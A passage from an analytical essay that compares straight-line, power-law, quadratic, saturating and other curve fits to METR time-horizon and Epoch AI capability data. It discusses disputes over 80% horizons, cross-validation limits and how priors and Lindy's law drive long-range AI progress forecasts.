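| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
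| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. The intervals also treat the human times as exact. According to the reanalysis, this makes them too narrow.

The power law could have fitted growth either slower or faster than exponential, and the fitted curve was faster. The reanalysis therefore finds no support for growth slower than exponential "at least when using this model". The saturating curve still fits equally well, because it can rise quickly through the existing data and level off afterwards. The data were least informative about a fifth curve, which has a singularity. The estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the analyst's prior.

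Later measurements may favour the faster curves. Faisal puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week in September 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach one month around spring 2027, near the early end of the quadratic's interval and a year before the start of the straight line's. But these figures come from METR's newer tasks, and a change of suite has shifted horizons before.

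### METR's replies to the reanalysis

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The reanalysis then added the older models. The four scores were even closer, within about 3 points, though all of the smooth curves fit poorly around a visible kink where the newer data begin. The reanalysis did not include a line with a break there.

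The longer series did not distinguish between the curves, though the researcher had expected it to. It suggested that a single smooth curve of any shape may be the wrong choice, as Epoch AI's comparison also found.

The other exchange concerned the 80% horizon. The reanalysis had claimed that METR's figures were about ten times too long because METR calculated them for a task of typical difficulty, without accounting for how the hardest tasks of a given length lower the average success rate. METR's side replied that its curve already reflects this variation in difficulty because it uses every task of each length. The reanalysis side conceded that its description of METR's method was wrong. For what was probably Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis estimated 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task.

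A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis treated errors in the human times, especially in experts' estimates, as real differences in difficulty. The dispute matters more for the trend's level than for its shape. Switching from typical to random tasks delays the projected date of 80% success on one-month tasks by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve, but it doesn't help us choose between the curves.

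### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI ran the most careful comparison in April 2026, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each by ordinary least squares and tested their forecasts with an expanding window. *t* is the time since the first model in the series:

| Curve | Formula | Can it show a slowdown? |
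|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | two lines | Yes |
| Line with at most one break | chosen by BIC | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*), *c* ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*², *c* ≥ 0 | No |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, *p* > 1 | No |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*), *c* > 0 | No |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | No |

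(On METR's measure, the single line means exponential growth in hours, and the exponential means double-exponential growth.)

The window started with at least four or five data points. The first fit used models up to January 2024 for METR's horizons and up to June 2024 for the ECI. Epoch AI measured the errors at five distances, from the next model to everything in the following 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, which kept it from picking the distance that suited a preferred curve.

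It then tested how robust each winner was by removing one data point at a time and checking whether the ranking changed. The set of best performers included any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three measures, and a single line did best on WeirdML V2. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on each of those three measures, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but that it couldn't "pin down a precise growth rate". Six-month forecasts are too short to distinguish curves that diverge over several years.

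The winning curve benefited from hindsight, which cross-validation doesn't remove. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had been a turning point, but a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known to split the data there. Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis had a more serious form of this problem because it chose its break date from the chart.

The study also had few independent tests. The ECI windows began in June 2024 and the study appeared in April 2026, which leaves room for only three non-overlapping six-month periods. WeirdML V2 had room for two. Refitting after every release produces many more errors to average, but these errors are not independent because neighbouring windows share most of their models.

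The choice of curves is the main limitation when using this comparison to look for a slowdown. Six of the eight curves can only be straight or bend upward, and none has a ceiling. That suited Epoch AI's question of whether progress had accelerated. With these curves, a gradual slowdown would have made the single line or one of the two curves with separate segments fit best. The method would be better suited to detecting a slowdown if the constrained parameters could take either sign and at least one curve levelled off.

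### Where priors decide

None of the analyses that measured errors in doublings or ECI points found that growth was slowing, and several found that it had sped up. The only clear finding of a slowdown came from an analysis that measured errors in minutes. The evidence for a speed-up is strongest in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models heavily.

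For forecasts years ahead, the prior probability of each curve matters more than its fit. Suppose a reader gives 40% to the straight line in the reanalysis, 40% to the two accelerating curves combined and 20% to the saturating one. Because the curves fit about equally well, the data barely change these probabilities. The reader should then put the chance of a 50% success rate on one-month tasks by the end of 2028 at about 73%. A reader who starts with 60% on the saturating curve, 20% on the straight line and 20% on the accelerating curves gets about 36% from an equally valid reading of the data.

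Priors can come from a theory of what drives progress, based on evidence from outside the series. Ge and colleagues say that their forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be determined from METR's trend. Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone predicting a ceiling should work from a model of inputs, such as data centres and better algorithms, and explain where existing forecasts of those inputs go wrong.

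For people without such a theory, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, by which a trend of unknown cause should last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for *T* years, the chance that it changes within the next *x* years is

*x* / (*T* + *x*)

Counting from 2019 gives *T* = 7 and a 22% chance that the trend will change within two years. Astral Codex Ten says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under this formula, and the average is infinite.

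The answer depends heavily on the date from which *T* is counted. Astral Codex Ten recommends counting from the last change in the trend's shape. If that was the speed-up of 2024, *T* is about 2, and the chance of another change within two years is 50%. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which could be a slowdown or a further speed-up.
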